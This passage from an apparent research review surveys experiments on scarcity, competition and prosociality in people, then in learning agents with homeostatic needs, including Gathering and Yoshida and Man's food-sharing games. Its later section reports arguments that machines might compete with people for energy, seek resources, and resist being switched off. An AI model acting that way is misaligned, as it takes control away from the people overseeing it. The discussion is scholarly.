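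Material scarcity had no relationship with cooperation. On a simple reading of the account, people who were short of money should have kept it in the first game. The sums may have been too small to make up for a lost job, but cooperating in an online game doesn't provide much company either, and under the account it still counts as a way to get company back. Without a threshold for how much an action has to restore, researchers can decide after seeing the results whether it restored enough to matter.

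Civai and colleagues think that scarcity makes people favour their own group in mixed societies, where they are unsure what to expect from others. In uniform farming communities, insiders and outsiders face the same hardship and expect each other to return favours, so scarcity can make people treat both groups more equally. This explanation fits the findings from Thailand and Guatemala. It also fits those on the Afghan farmers, who may have punished less because they knew that they might need leniency themselves. But Civai and colleagues designed the explanation to account for these findings, so they can't also count as successful predictions.

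The Namibian herders are a better test of the account, and they don't fit it well. They shared an ethnic group, language, religion and way of life, so on that account we should expect leniency among them, but those on the poorer land were more destructive. Destroying a partner's money cost a herder a dollar and earned nothing, yet Civai and colleagues cite this study as an example of people behaving antisocially to get what they lack.

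The account also includes a more specific claim about inequality, based on a computer model of farmers who share water. In the model, scarcity undermined cooperation most when some farmers owned much more land than others. Penalties hardly affected the rich farmers, who took more than their share, and the poorer ones copied them. The model shows only that its assumptions lead to this result, but this part of the account, at least, gives researchers a prediction to test. They could measure how land is distributed in real villages before a dry season, then see whether cooperation fails most where ownership is most unequal.

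So far, Civai and colleagues' account classifies the findings more than it predicts them. They also expect villages that face the same hardship to benefit from helping each other, but mutual insurance fails when hardship is shared. The two ideas make different predictions about neighbouring villages that plant different crops. If common hardship makes people treat outsiders fairly, favouritism in the lean season should fall most when both villages harvest at the same time. If insurance is the reason, it should fall most when their harvests come months apart, because each village then has food to spare when the other is hungry.

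## Since 2011: competition, empathy and moral conduct

In 1989 Lanzetta and Englis found that people who expected to compete with someone didn't find that person's distress unpleasant, but the participants had no chance to help or harm anyone. Since 2011, psychologists have asked whether people who enjoy a rival's misfortune also want to hurt the rival, and economists have tested whether competing makes people treat others worse. Competition clearly changes how people feel about their rivals, but its effect on how people behave is small on average and varies a great deal between experiments.

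### Red Sox and Yankees fans

Schadenfreude is pleasure at someone else's misfortune. In *Us Versus Them* (2011), Cikara and two colleagues looked for it in 18 devoted fans of the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees, rival baseball teams. The fans lay in a brain scanner, watched simple animations of baseball plays, and rated how much pleasure, anger and pain each one gave them. They enjoyed seeing the rival team fail, even when it was playing the Baltimore Orioles instead of their own team. Plays that went their way also increased activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards.

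About two weeks later, the fans rated how likely they were to do various things to a fan of the rival team and to an Orioles fan, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely).

| Behaviour | Rival fan | Orioles fan |
|---|---|---|
| Heckle | 7.50 | 5.22 |
| Insult personally | 4.44 | 2.44 |
| Threaten | 2.66 | 1.56 |
| Throw food or drink | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| Hit | 1.83 | 1.28 |
| Shove | 1.78 | 1.39 |

The differences for throwing and shoving were not statistically significant. The largest differences were for heckling and insults, which many fans consider part of watching baseball.

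Fans whose ventral striatum responded more strongly said they were more likely to harm rival fans in particular (r = 0.44). Reported pleasure was also correlated with this stated likelihood of harm, but the correlation was not significant (r = 0.37). Cikara concluded that brain activity predicted harm better than reported pleasure did, but with 18 people, 0.44 and 0.37 are practically the same. The first correlation was significant only in a one-sided test, and its rough 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.75. The measure of brain activity also included the fans' response to their own team's successes, so it may partly reflect how much they cared about baseball.

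Lehr, Ferreira and Banaji (2017) measured how strongly fans of the same two teams felt by asking how much they would pay for gains to their own team and for losses to the other. They found that fans could take more pleasure in a powerful rival's loss than in their own team's gain, even in matters with no direct bearing on the competition.

### Invented teams

Baseball fans have years of grievances, so their dislike of each other may not come from competition itself. Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues avoided this problem in *Their pain gives us pleasure* (2014) by inventing teams. They recruited 320 people online and randomly assigned each to the Eagles or the Rattlers, names borrowed from the Robbers Cave camp. Everyone learned that the two teams were solving puzzles and had completed 82 and 84 tasks so far.

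In the competitive condition, only the first team to reach 100 tasks would get a bonus. In the cooperative condition, everyone would get it once the teams reached 200 tasks between them. In the independent condition, each team would get it on reaching 100, whatever the other did.

Participants then read short stories about members of both teams, such as a man soaked by a taxi driving through a puddle or a woman who ate a really good sandwich. None of these events affected the contest. After each story, participants rated on two sliders how bad and how good it made them feel. The table shows how much their reactions to the two teams differed, in standard units. These figures come from repeated ratings by the same people, so they aren't comparable with the SMDs for stress.

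| Reaction | Competing | Independent | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt worse about own team's misfortunes | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Felt better about own team's good fortune | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Felt better about other team's misfortunes | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Felt worse about other team's good fortune | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Being on different teams alone produced some bias, but competition roughly doubled it, and cooperation nearly removed it. Even competitors reported feeling more bad than good about a rival's misfortune, with averages above 0.4 for feeling bad and below 0.4 for feeling good on sliders from 0 to 1.

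In another version with 57 people, Cikara and colleagues asked how the person in the story felt, and participants judged the feelings of both teams alike. Competition therefore made participants less bothered by a rival's misery (affective empathy) but no less able to recognize it (a simple kind of cognitive empathy).

A gap in empathy between the two teams could mean that people felt more for their own side or less for the other. To find out which, the researchers added stories about people on neither team. The 48 participants reacted to these people much as they did to their own teammates, and showed less empathy only for the rivals.

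Two further experiments, with 45 and 49 people, tested whether people resent rivals only while they could still lose to them. Halfway through, participants learned that their team had pulled ahead or had won outright. Neither piece of news detectably reduced the bias, although samples this small could have missed a modest reduction. The bias was smaller when a diagram, supposedly of all the players' social network, showed Eagles and Rattlers mixed together than when it showed two separate clusters, even though the teams were still competing.

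These participants could not help or hurt the people they read about. Cikara and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Hein and others in which sports fans whose brain reward regions responded more to a rival fan's suffering were less willing to relieve that person's pain. This finding bears more directly on helping, but it is also a correlation. Intense dislike of the other side could separately cause both the enjoyment and the refusal to help.

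### Forty-five experiments on the same question

Adam Smith thought markets, which depend on competition, would make people more civilised, while Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen expected them to bring out the worst in people. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech seemed to find evidence for the second view. More of their participants gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. But later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results.

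Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, suspected that the designs were responsible. They invited research teams to design an online experiment comparing a competitive condition with a control, and let each team decide what counted as competition and as moral behaviour. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers picked 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each.

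The experiments had little in common. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, which let the researchers measure how much they lied. They earned 10 pence for each puzzle, and competitors earned another 70 pence if they reported more than another participant. In another, participants positioned sliders on a screen, and the best of 25 competitors won £10. Participants then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, competitors in groups of four received symbolic medals for their performance. Everyone could then pay a small amount to raise or lower the other players' earnings.

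Across all 45 experiments, competition made behaviour slightly worse (SMD −0.086, 95% interval −0.144 to −0.027). In a dictator game with a standard deviation of 18 tokens, that would mean giving about one and a half tokens less. The estimate is close to the −0.06 that Nitschke and colleagues found for stress, but the larger sample makes it clear that the average is below zero. The organisers reported all 45 results, so the estimate is also free of publication bias.

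Results varied widely between experiments. Seven showed a negative effect with a p-value below 0.05, two showed a positive effect, and the other 36 showed no clear effect. The usual measure of scatter was 161.5, whereas chance alone would produce about 44. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten.

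This matters for anyone reading a single study. An experiment with 400 people has a standard error of about 0.108 from chance alone. The researcher's choice of design adds its own uncertainty, and the two combine like this:

√(0.108² + 0.169²) ≈ 0.20

A single experiment on this question could therefore easily produce any result from −0.48 to 0.31. Even unlimited participants would only narrow that range to −0.42 to 0.25. A huge experiment measures the effect of one design very precisely but reveals little about the others, so the only solution is to run more designs.

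Most of the experiments on stress and scarcity also used one procedure each. Nobody has similarly measured how much their results depend on design, but there is no obvious reason they should depend on it less. If they depend on it as much, differences in design would be enough to explain many of the contradictions between them, without a deeper explanation such as a difference between men and women or between hormones.

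Huber and colleagues examined which features of the experimental designs affected the results. They compared experiments on cheating, charity and generosity to other participants, experiments with and without prize money, and experiments where bad behaviour did or didn't help people win. Together, these features explained only about 6% of the variation in results. The teams had also rated each other's designs for quality, but the ratings didn't predict the results.

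The pooled figure is an uncertain guide to how much people care. Twenty-three of the 45 experiments measured cheating or deception, and only 18 measured giving. In the puzzle experiment, competitors could earn an extra 70 pence by lying, so they might lie more because lying paid better, even if they cared about honesty as much as everyone else. Bad behaviour could help people win in 26 of the experiments. The participants were also strangers who met only online, and people who compete with a neighbour or colleague may behave differently.

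### Tournaments and lotteries

Buser and Dreber (2016), in *The Flipside of Comparative Payment Schemes*, tested whether competition makes people less cooperative afterwards, when they are dealing with people they didn't compete against and cooperating can't affect who wins. These conditions removed the competitive incentive to behave badly.

The 1,700 participants, all in the United States, spent two minutes moving sliders to the number 50 on scales with different end points. The first group earned 4 cents per slider. People in the second group earned 16 cents per slider if they beat three others, and nothing if they didn't. In the third group, a lottery decided which of four people would earn 16 cents per slider. The fourth group competed like the second, but learned immediately whether they had won.

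Everyone then played a public goods game with three new people. Each player had 80 cents to keep or pay into the pot, which the experimenters doubled.

| How people were paid for the first task | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| 4 cents per slider | 52 cents |
| Tournament, result unknown | 46 cents |
| Lottery, result unknown | 45 cents |
| Tournament, told they had won | 44 cents |
| Tournament, told they had lost | 42 cents |

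The drop from 52 to 46 cents is an SMD of roughly −0.17. This is about double the average that Huber and colleagues later found, but well within the range they would expect from a single design.

People in the lottery hadn't tried to beat anyone, yet they contributed as little as those in the tournament, so striving against others can't be the whole explanation. Disappointment and uncertainty don't explain the result well either, because people who knew they had won contributed no more than those still waiting to find out. Perhaps a payment scheme with one winner and three losers is enough to make people look after their own interests.

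Buser and Dreber think the payment schemes reminded people of competitive norms. In a second experiment, unscrambling sentences that contained competitive words reduced people's contributions by a similar amount. This fits their explanation, but the audit of scarcity research is a reason for some caution about results from brief verbal reminders.

Grosch, Ibañez and Viceisza (2022), in *Competition and prosociality*, studied workers on a banana plantation in Ghana who assembled ballpoint pens in pairs. Some could earn more by beating their partner, some by reaching a target, and some by chance. The researchers measured cooperation and generosity before and after the task. Competition reduced both compared with the target scheme, but only when the pay gap between winners and losers was large. The plantation had been considering new bonuses and decided against competitive ones.

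The results of the two experiments differ on some important points. In Ghana, competition made people more selfish than random pay did, while in the American experiment the tournament and the lottery had the same effect. Mainly the winners cooperated less in Ghana, whereas the American losers contributed slightly less than the winners, though the difference could be due to chance. Buser and Dreber also describe an experiment by Chen in which losers, but not winners, were less likely to give 10 cents to charity.

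Some of this may be because the Ghanaian workers played the later games with the person they had just competed against, while the Americans played with strangers. A winner in Ghana who kept the money was keeping it from the opponent they had beaten, perhaps because winning made them feel entitled to it. That is a narrower effect than becoming less cooperative with everyone.

### When groups compete

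In most of these experiments, each person competed alone. Competition between groups can encourage people to help those on their own side. Suppose that eight salespeople work in two teams of four and their manager offers a prize of £400. If the prize goes to the best individual, people are discouraged from helping a colleague close a sale, because that colleague is a rival. If it goes to the better team and its members share it equally, helping a teammate improves the helper's own chance of winning £100. The contest is zero-sum in both cases.

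Group competition can also make people harsher towards the other side. Buser and Dreber describe an experiment in which competition between Swiss army platoons led soldiers to punish outsiders more, even without a good reason. This may be because people think less about themselves as individuals when they act as part of a group. *Reduced self-referential neural response during intergroup competition predicts competitor harm* (Cikara, Jenkins and colleagues, 2014) found that people whose brains responded less to information about themselves during a group contest were more willing to harm their competitors.

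War is an extreme form of competition between groups. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies that compared people who had experienced more wartime violence with people who had experienced less. In economic games, those who had experienced more were about 0.25 standard deviations more prosocial towards their own group. Towards outsiders, the difference was 0.04 and not significant. People who had experienced more violence were also more active in local groups, and the effect didn't seem to fade with time.

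Eight years after the civil war in Sierra Leone, researchers had people there divide money. Victims of violence were 23 percentage points less likely than other people to choose selfishly when the recipient came from their own village, but no less likely to when the recipient came from a distant one. In a study of young street footballers in Sierra Leone, those who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but no more to their opponents, and also received more yellow and red cards.

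Tajikistan is an exception. Neighbours often fought neighbours in its civil war, and people who had experienced more violence later trusted others from their own village less. The effect was strongest where people from opposing sides lived close together. An anonymous partner from the same village might have been on the other side, so the village was no longer a single group.

People don't experience violence at random. Attackers may target leading families, who are also active in the community, and cooperative people may be more likely to join a local defence force. The least cooperative may have moved away. Bauer and colleagues found similar effects across studies that dealt with these problems in different ways, which is reassuring, but they acknowledge that no method removes them entirely. The studies also compare people within one society, so they can't show whether war made the society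 as a whole more cooperative.

It is also unclear whether rivalry between groups causes the effect. A study of crime victims in 70 countries found at least as large an increase in community participation, and most crimes are presumably not attacks by one group on another. Victims may instead depend more on their neighbours after losing property or feeling unsafe, so helping works as insurance, as it does for farmers in a bad year.

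### War and outsiders

The meta-analysis estimate for outsiders comes from only four sets of results, so a moderate fall is still possible. More recent research gives some reason to suspect one. *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, by Kibris, Pickard and Uler, used a natural experiment. Circumstances beyond people's control determined who experienced the fighting, so it's less likely that generous people had sought out danger. Exposure to conflict didn't change how much people gave to their own group, but it reduced what they gave to outsiders. A related study of Turkish conscripts, *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, found that conflict increased hostility towards minorities and did little to make the men more active in social or political life.

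These findings differ from those of the 2016 meta-analysis. In the studies that Bauer and colleagues pooled, people became kinder to insiders, while their treatment of outsiders did not change. In the natural experiment, people became less generous to outsiders, and their generosity to insiders did not change. The invented teams also showed this second pattern, without any violence. The difference matters in practice because a war that produced the first pattern would at least make people kinder to insiders.

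How researchers measure exposure can even reverse the result. Hoch, Pondorfer and Shkola (2025), in *Conflict and social capital*, studied Ukrainians after the Russian invasion. People in places with more recorded war events were less prosocial, but people who reported more personal experience of the war were more prosocial. Perhaps helpful people see more of a war because they volunteer, take in refugees or stay behind to look after relatives. That would bias studies that rely on self-reports. In the 2016 meta-analysis, however, studies that measured personal exposure tended to find smaller effects than those that measured violence in an area, so self-reports can't explain all of the increase.

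People also treat some outsiders differently from others. Bertelli and Kurdi (2026), in *Inter‐Group Cooperation and Conflict. Experimental Evidence From Yemen*, used mobile phones to run a public goods game between people across Yemen during the war. Each person played once with someone from their own region and once with someone from another region, on either the same or the opposite side of the conflict. People cooperated less with outsiders from the opposite side than with outsiders from their own side. Those who had been heavily exposed to the war cooperated more within their own region. The hostility towards the opposite side appeared mainly among players from the north, where religious identity is most closely tied to the conflict, and it was stronger where the fighting was heavier.

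*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025) similarly found that the same people can favour their own group more strongly over one set of outsiders than over another. A study whose outsiders come from a "distant village" may therefore miss hostility that people feel only towards enemies. That could be why Bauer and colleagues found almost no change towards outsiders, since the distant villagers in Sierra Leone were not necessarily enemies.

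### Believing that only one side can win

A situation's payoffs determine whether it is zero-sum, but people act on what they believe the payoffs are. Workers may think that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for them, even if immigrants also create jobs by spending their wages. Workers who believe this might refuse to help a newcomer whose success would not harm them.

People seem very quick to see competition. In the experiment with three kinds of teams, Cikara and colleagues excluded 74 people who gave the wrong answer about how the teams were related. Only two of them were in the competitive condition. Nearly all the others thought the teams were competing, although the instructions had stressed that they were not. Assuming each condition had equal numbers, about a third of the people in the independent and cooperative conditions made this mistake.

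Leaving these people out may have exaggerated the effect of competition, because two of the three conditions lost the people who were quickest to see rivalry, while the third lost almost nobody. The excluded participants were also the best test of whether believing in a contest is enough to reduce empathy. If it is, they should have reacted to the other team much as the real competitors did.

Other findings suggest that belief does matter, at least for feelings. Lanzetta and Englis's participants only expected to compete. Cikara and colleagues also cite research in which people took pleasure in the misfortunes of groups with a reputation for competitiveness, even without an open contest. The tournament players in the American experiment may have carried a competitive outlook into a public goods game where everyone could gain.

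But none of these studies changed only the belief that one side's gain is the other's loss and then measured help. To do that, researchers could give everyone the same game, with the same payoffs, and describe it truthfully in two ways. One description would emphasise what each side can lose to the other, and the second what both can gain together. Participants would then say whether they held that belief, and have a chance to spend money or effort helping someone on the other team, without affecting their own result.

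If the description changed both the belief and the amount of help, correcting mistaken beliefs might make people kinder without changing any incentives. If it changed only the belief, people who see the world as zero-sum may be less generous for some other reason, such as having lost out before. Correct information wouldn't help much in a contest that really is zero-sum, because the competitors are right about what they stand to lose. The organisers would have to change the prize, as the staff at Robbers Cave did when they replaced the knives with a water supply that both groups needed.

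## Since 2017: learning agents with needs of their own

A programmer can set how much a simulated agent cares about another, which a psychologist can't do with a volunteer and a stranger. The programmer also controls how much food the agent's world contains and what the agent gains by attacking a rival. Since 2017, researchers have studied fights over scarce food among simulated agents that didn't need it. Separately, they have tested whether agents that need food to keep themselves going will help others do the same, but only where food was plentiful.

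### Fighting over apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, introduced a game called Gathering. Two players move around a grid collecting apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a set number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

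The players were neural networks that learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. They began by acting at random and gradually favoured actions that earned them more apples. Leibo and colleagues created many versions of the game, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after two hits. They trained the players for 40 million steps in each version, then measured how often they fired.

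Players fired more when apples grew back slowly and when two hits kept the rival away for longer. When apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, the players didn't learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues also matched peaceful players against aggressive ones. Where private and common interests conflicted, the result was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would collect more if neither attacked than if both did.

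Players that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, because removing a rival brings extra apples only later. Players with larger networks also attacked more, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In the researchers' second game, two wolves got more reward by catching their prey together, and the larger networks cooperated more. The more capable learners were therefore better at learning whichever difficult skill brought more reward, not kinder or nastier in general.

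In both Gathering and the Namibian study, there was more aggression where less grew. But the herders who destroyed a partner's money gained nothing by it, while a player in Gathering that removed its rival got more apples. The players had also never cared about each other, so scarcity can't have made them care less, only given them more to gain by attacking.

The players didn't need the apples either. A player with 500 gained as much from the next one as a player with none, and a player that found nothing didn't starve. Each player also learned in a single version of the game, so the experiment doesn't show how a player that was used to having plenty of apples would act in a shortage. Researchers still use Gathering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, uses it to test strategies that language models write.

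### Machines with something to lose

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but only because an engineer programmed it to. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed giving machines their own goal of keeping themselves intact. Living things do this through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range they can survive. Man and Damasio see feelings as the mind's way of registering how well this is going.

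Man and Damasio wanted to build robots from soft, fragile materials so that the robots would have to look after themselves. Engineers usually try to make robots tougher, and *Mind the matter*, an article on robots inspired by living things, quotes the pair as beginning the design "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability". Man and Damasio expected such machines to have something equivalent to feelings and to cope better with changing surroundings.

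They later tried a simple version with Hartmut Neven in *Need is All You Need* (2022). A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, depended for its upkeep on the items it sorted. They wanted to help the program adapt when the right answers changed over time. The program was the only agent, so it had nobody to care about.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued in *Preventing antisocial robots* that engineers had concentrated on machines that recognise emotions and perform suitable responses. This approach, they said, leaves out affective empathy and encourages sociopathic behaviour. They wanted machines that are fully empathic and vulnerable themselves. Their idea is presumably that a machine that can be harmed has something in common with a person in trouble, and can treat that trouble as a version of its own.

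Human sociopaths are a problem for this argument. They get hungry and ill like everyone else and, as Crable notes, fear consequences for themselves, yet they feel little concern for others. Vulnerability may be necessary for affective empathy, but it clearly isn't enough.

Damasio has received a US patent for a way to link a machine's "health" to its conduct. As Crable describes it, undesired actions would upset the machine's internal balance and good ones would steady it. Such a machine might behave well without empathy, but its designers would have to decide in advance which actions are good. Damasio's colleague Jonas Kaplan points out in the same article that a flexible AI will be able to do harmful things that nobody anticipated.

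### Rivals for energy

One objection to building machines with needs is that they will compete with people to meet them. According to *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, a 2023 article, creatures that need energy live together peacefully only when there is plenty of it. Superintelligent machines could therefore come into conflict with people over energy, and people would have little chance of winning.

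This is too pessimistic as a general rule about living things, since Afghan and Thai farmers gave away about as much in the lean season as after the harvest. But the objection only requires that a machine sometimes do better by taking energy than by sharing it, as the players in Gathering did with apples.

Machines without needs might compete for resources too. Man and Damasio cite Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. If Omohundro is right, the objection applies to capable machines in general, and giving them needs would add to an existing problem.

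According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio suggested two rules for robots, "feel good" and "feel empathy". They thought robots with feelings would not be dangerous if they also knew about the feelings of others. But someone can know what others feel without caring about them, as a confidence trickster does. Man's later experiments with Yoshida also count against the idea that this knowledge is enough, because agents that could see a partner's need did nothing about it.

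Damasio also contributed to a fuller reply, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025). It starts with an agent that can break down permanently. To avoid getting stuck, such an agent should keep many options open. The researchers call this empowerment, meaning how much the agent's actions influence what happens later. Other agents can add to or reduce those options, and agents that pool resources and information can often do far more than each could alone. An agent that plans far enough ahead should therefore help keep its partners working. On this view, treating life as a zero-sum contest is "frequently maladaptive", because it leaves everyone with fewer options.

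They also argue that an agent's sense of self can expand. An agent never fully controls its own body, so control alone can't determine what counts as part of the agent. It may come to treat a reliable, well-coordinated partner as part of itself, and look after the partner for that reason.

The first part of the reply resembles the argument that selfish farmers should share grain as insurance, and it has a similar weakness: it works only when the agents depend on each other enough, as Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge. *Rise of artificial general intelligence* raises the possibility that advanced machines will no longer depend on people for energy, in which case the argument would give them much less reason to help. The second part could lead to parochialism, because care that extends to partners that are reliable and easy to coordinate with is unlikely to extend to a rival for the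 same power supply.

The researchers concede that self-preservation "carries risks", since an agent that wants to persist might resist being switched off. They suspect that powerful machines with no stake in the world are more dangerous, but they offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of machine. They leave for future work the question of how their agents would behave in competition.

### Feeding a partner

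Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested whether agents with needs would share food. They based their simplest game on experiments in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. They developed the work further in the 2025 study.

The game has two agents, the Possessor and the Partner, each with either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it gets food. Only the Possessor can act. At each step it either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets the Partner's energy to high. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

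The Possessor's motivation comes from a quantity called its drive, which measures how far it is from the state it should be in:

D = −ln P

Here P is 0.95 when its energy is high and 0.05 when it is low, so the drive is about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one. The Possessor earns a reward whenever its drive falls and pays a penalty whenever it rises. In some versions, the Partner's drive counts as well:

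D = D(own) + w × D(partner)

Yoshida and Man set the coupling weight, w, to 0.5, so the partner's hunger counted half as much as the Possessor's own. They compared four conditions, with 20 training runs in each.

| Condition | Possessor sees Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
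| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, without knowing whether the Partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was low |

Seeing the Partner's need therefore made no real difference by itself, while coupling led to sharing even when the Possessor couldn't see the need. Combining the two worked best, because the Possessor didn't waste meals on a Partner that was already full.

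The failure of sight alone is not surprising. Yoshida and Man show that eating is always the best choice for a Possessor that responds only to its own drive, because passing the food always leaves it at risk of hunger. Information about the Partner can't change that. So the experiment clearly shows that knowing about a need isn't a motive to meet it, but any competent learner would have given the same result.

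Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the result to support their 2025 argument, since care appeared once the agent's "self" included its partner. But Yoshida and Man made that extension, not the agents, by writing the partner's need into the agent's drive. Vulnerable agents without this addition let their partners starve.

The game isn't a fair test of the rest of that argument either. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent to protect a partner whose loss would cut its own future short. The Partner's starvation ended the run for both agents, but the Possessor had no incentive to prevent this. Its rewards came only from changes in drive, so it lost 2.94 points by becoming hungry and regained them by eating. These losses and gains largely cancelled out over time, and a fed Possessor gained nothing from a longer run. If it had earned a point for every step it survived, it might have learned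 to feed the Partner without any coupling.

### Carrying food and reading faces

In a second game, the agents stood at opposite ends of a row of five positions. The Possessor had to fetch food from its own end and either eat it or carry it to the Partner. Energy was now a number that fell by 0.003 at each step and rose by 0.1 with each meal. The target energy was 0, the drive was the square of the distance from that target, and the run ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1.

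In the 2025 study, Yoshida and Man also made the Partner's need harder to detect. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. Both agents produced expressions by the same fixed rule, so the Possessor could learn to decode them by comparing its own expressions with its own energy, then use what it had learned to read the Partner's. This is a bit like recognising pain in someone's face because you know what your own face does when you are in pain. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average.

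| Condition | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's expression or decoded state | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Coupled to the Partner's decoded state | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

A partner that starts at 0 and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps. The agents that only saw the need lasted hardly any longer, so they probably gave their partners almost nothing. Coupled agents kept themselves and their partners alive at least six times as long. The advantage of combining coupling with sight is less certain, because the coupled agents' margins of error were about 370 to 560 steps.

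Coupled agents that used an untrained decoder, which produces essentially arbitrary numbers, still kept their partners alive for more than 1,000 steps on average. Yoshida and Man don't have a firm explanation for this. The result suggests that some of the help didn't depend on reading the Partner's state correctly, so long survival alone doesn't prove accurate empathy.

In a third game, both agents could move around an open field and feed each other. At every step, each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move. The immobile agent would then die in about 300 steps unless its partner brought it food. Coupled agents learned to rescue each other, while uncoupled ones didn't.

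A selfish agent in this setting had almost nothing to gain from a partner's future help, because the agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step. A reward 100 steps away counted for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. An accident was typically much further than 500 steps away. Accidents usually happen to one agent at a time, so this still seems to be a good setting for mutual insurance. Longer planning might make uncoupled agents kinder here, although it made the players in Gathering more aggressive.

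Food was plentiful in all of these conditions, and Yoshida and Man didn't vary the supply. In the row of five positions, the Possessor could feed itself and its partner once each in 12 steps. That gave each agent 0.1 units of energy, nearly three times the 0.036 it used in that time. In the simplest game, there was a meal at every step, but each agent needed one only about every ten steps.

### What hunger would do to sharing

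We can work out from the rules of the simplest game how a shortage might affect sharing. Yoshida and Man didn't make this calculation, which looks only one step ahead. Suppose the Partner is hungry and the Possessor can see this. Being low on energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive, so feeding the Partner is worth w × 2.94 to the Possessor.

If the Possessor is fed, eating keeps it that way, while passing the food leaves a 10% chance that it will be hungry at the next step. The expected cost is 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29. It should share when

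w × 2.94 > 0.1 × 2.94, or w > 0.1

If the Possessor is hungry too, passing the food means that it certainly stays hungry. It should then share only when

w × 2.94 > 2.94, or w > 1

With the weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man used, the Possessor shares when it is fed and eats when it is hungry. The weight is the same in both cases and only the agent's own need changes, though an observer might conclude that hunger made it care less.

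When food comes at every step, this does the Partner little harm. A hungry Possessor eats, is certain to get more food at the next step, and then passes that food on. The Partner waits one extra step, and it can survive nine.

If food comes less often, the two thresholds stay the same, even if we add up the effects over the whole gap between meals. But the Possessor is more often hungry when food arrives, and a partner that gets nothing has to wait longer.

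| Food comes | Chance that a fed Possessor that shares is hungry at the next meal | Wait for a partner that gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10% | 1 step |
| Every 3 steps | 27% | 3 steps |
| Every 5 steps | 41% | 5 steps |
| Every 10 steps | 65% | 10 steps, which ends the run |

With food every five steps, a Possessor that has just eaten has a 34% chance of being hungry again at the next meal. If it eats both times, a Partner that was already hungry starves. So a weight of 0.5 can be enough to keep both agents alive when food is plentiful but too low when it is scarce.

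Raising the weight above 1 wouldn't solve this. The Possessor would then go hungry to feed its partner, and the run would end if it starved. Taking turns might work better, but an agent would have to plan several meals ahead to discover that. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to consider later rewards, so agents trained in a shortage might do better than this calculation suggests.

The sudden switch from sharing to eating also comes partly from having only two energy levels. In the game with five positions, the drive grows with the square of the shortfall. Ignoring the time it takes to carry food, a Possessor with a weight of 0.5 should therefore feed the Partner when the Partner's shortfall is more than about twice the Possessor's own. It would keep sharing in a shortage, but the Partner would reach −1 and die while the Possessor was still at about −0.5. Hungry volunteers shared about as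 much as fed ones, so they behaved more like this Possessor than the one with two energy levels, although they had missed only a meal or two.

### Adding shortage and rivals

Some newer studies include shortage. Sanyal's toy agent (2026) didn't reliably rescue its partner when it burned energy faster. This roughly fits the calculation, because burning energy faster has much the same effect as getting food less often. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) halved the number of jobs available to language-model agents that had to earn their energy, and the agents' giving changed only a little.

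*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a world with both needs and conflict. Agents lose a point of health at every step, restore it with food and water, and can attack each other or reproduce. An agent benefits when others that share its genes do well, so genetic similarity works rather like a coupling weight that varies between partners.

When resources are plentiful, any two agents that share a gene should cooperate. In a shortage, helping a distant relative uses up food that could go to a closer one, so cooperation might continue only between agents that share more than half their genes. If A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other, A would cooperate with both, while B and C would probably learn to attack each other.

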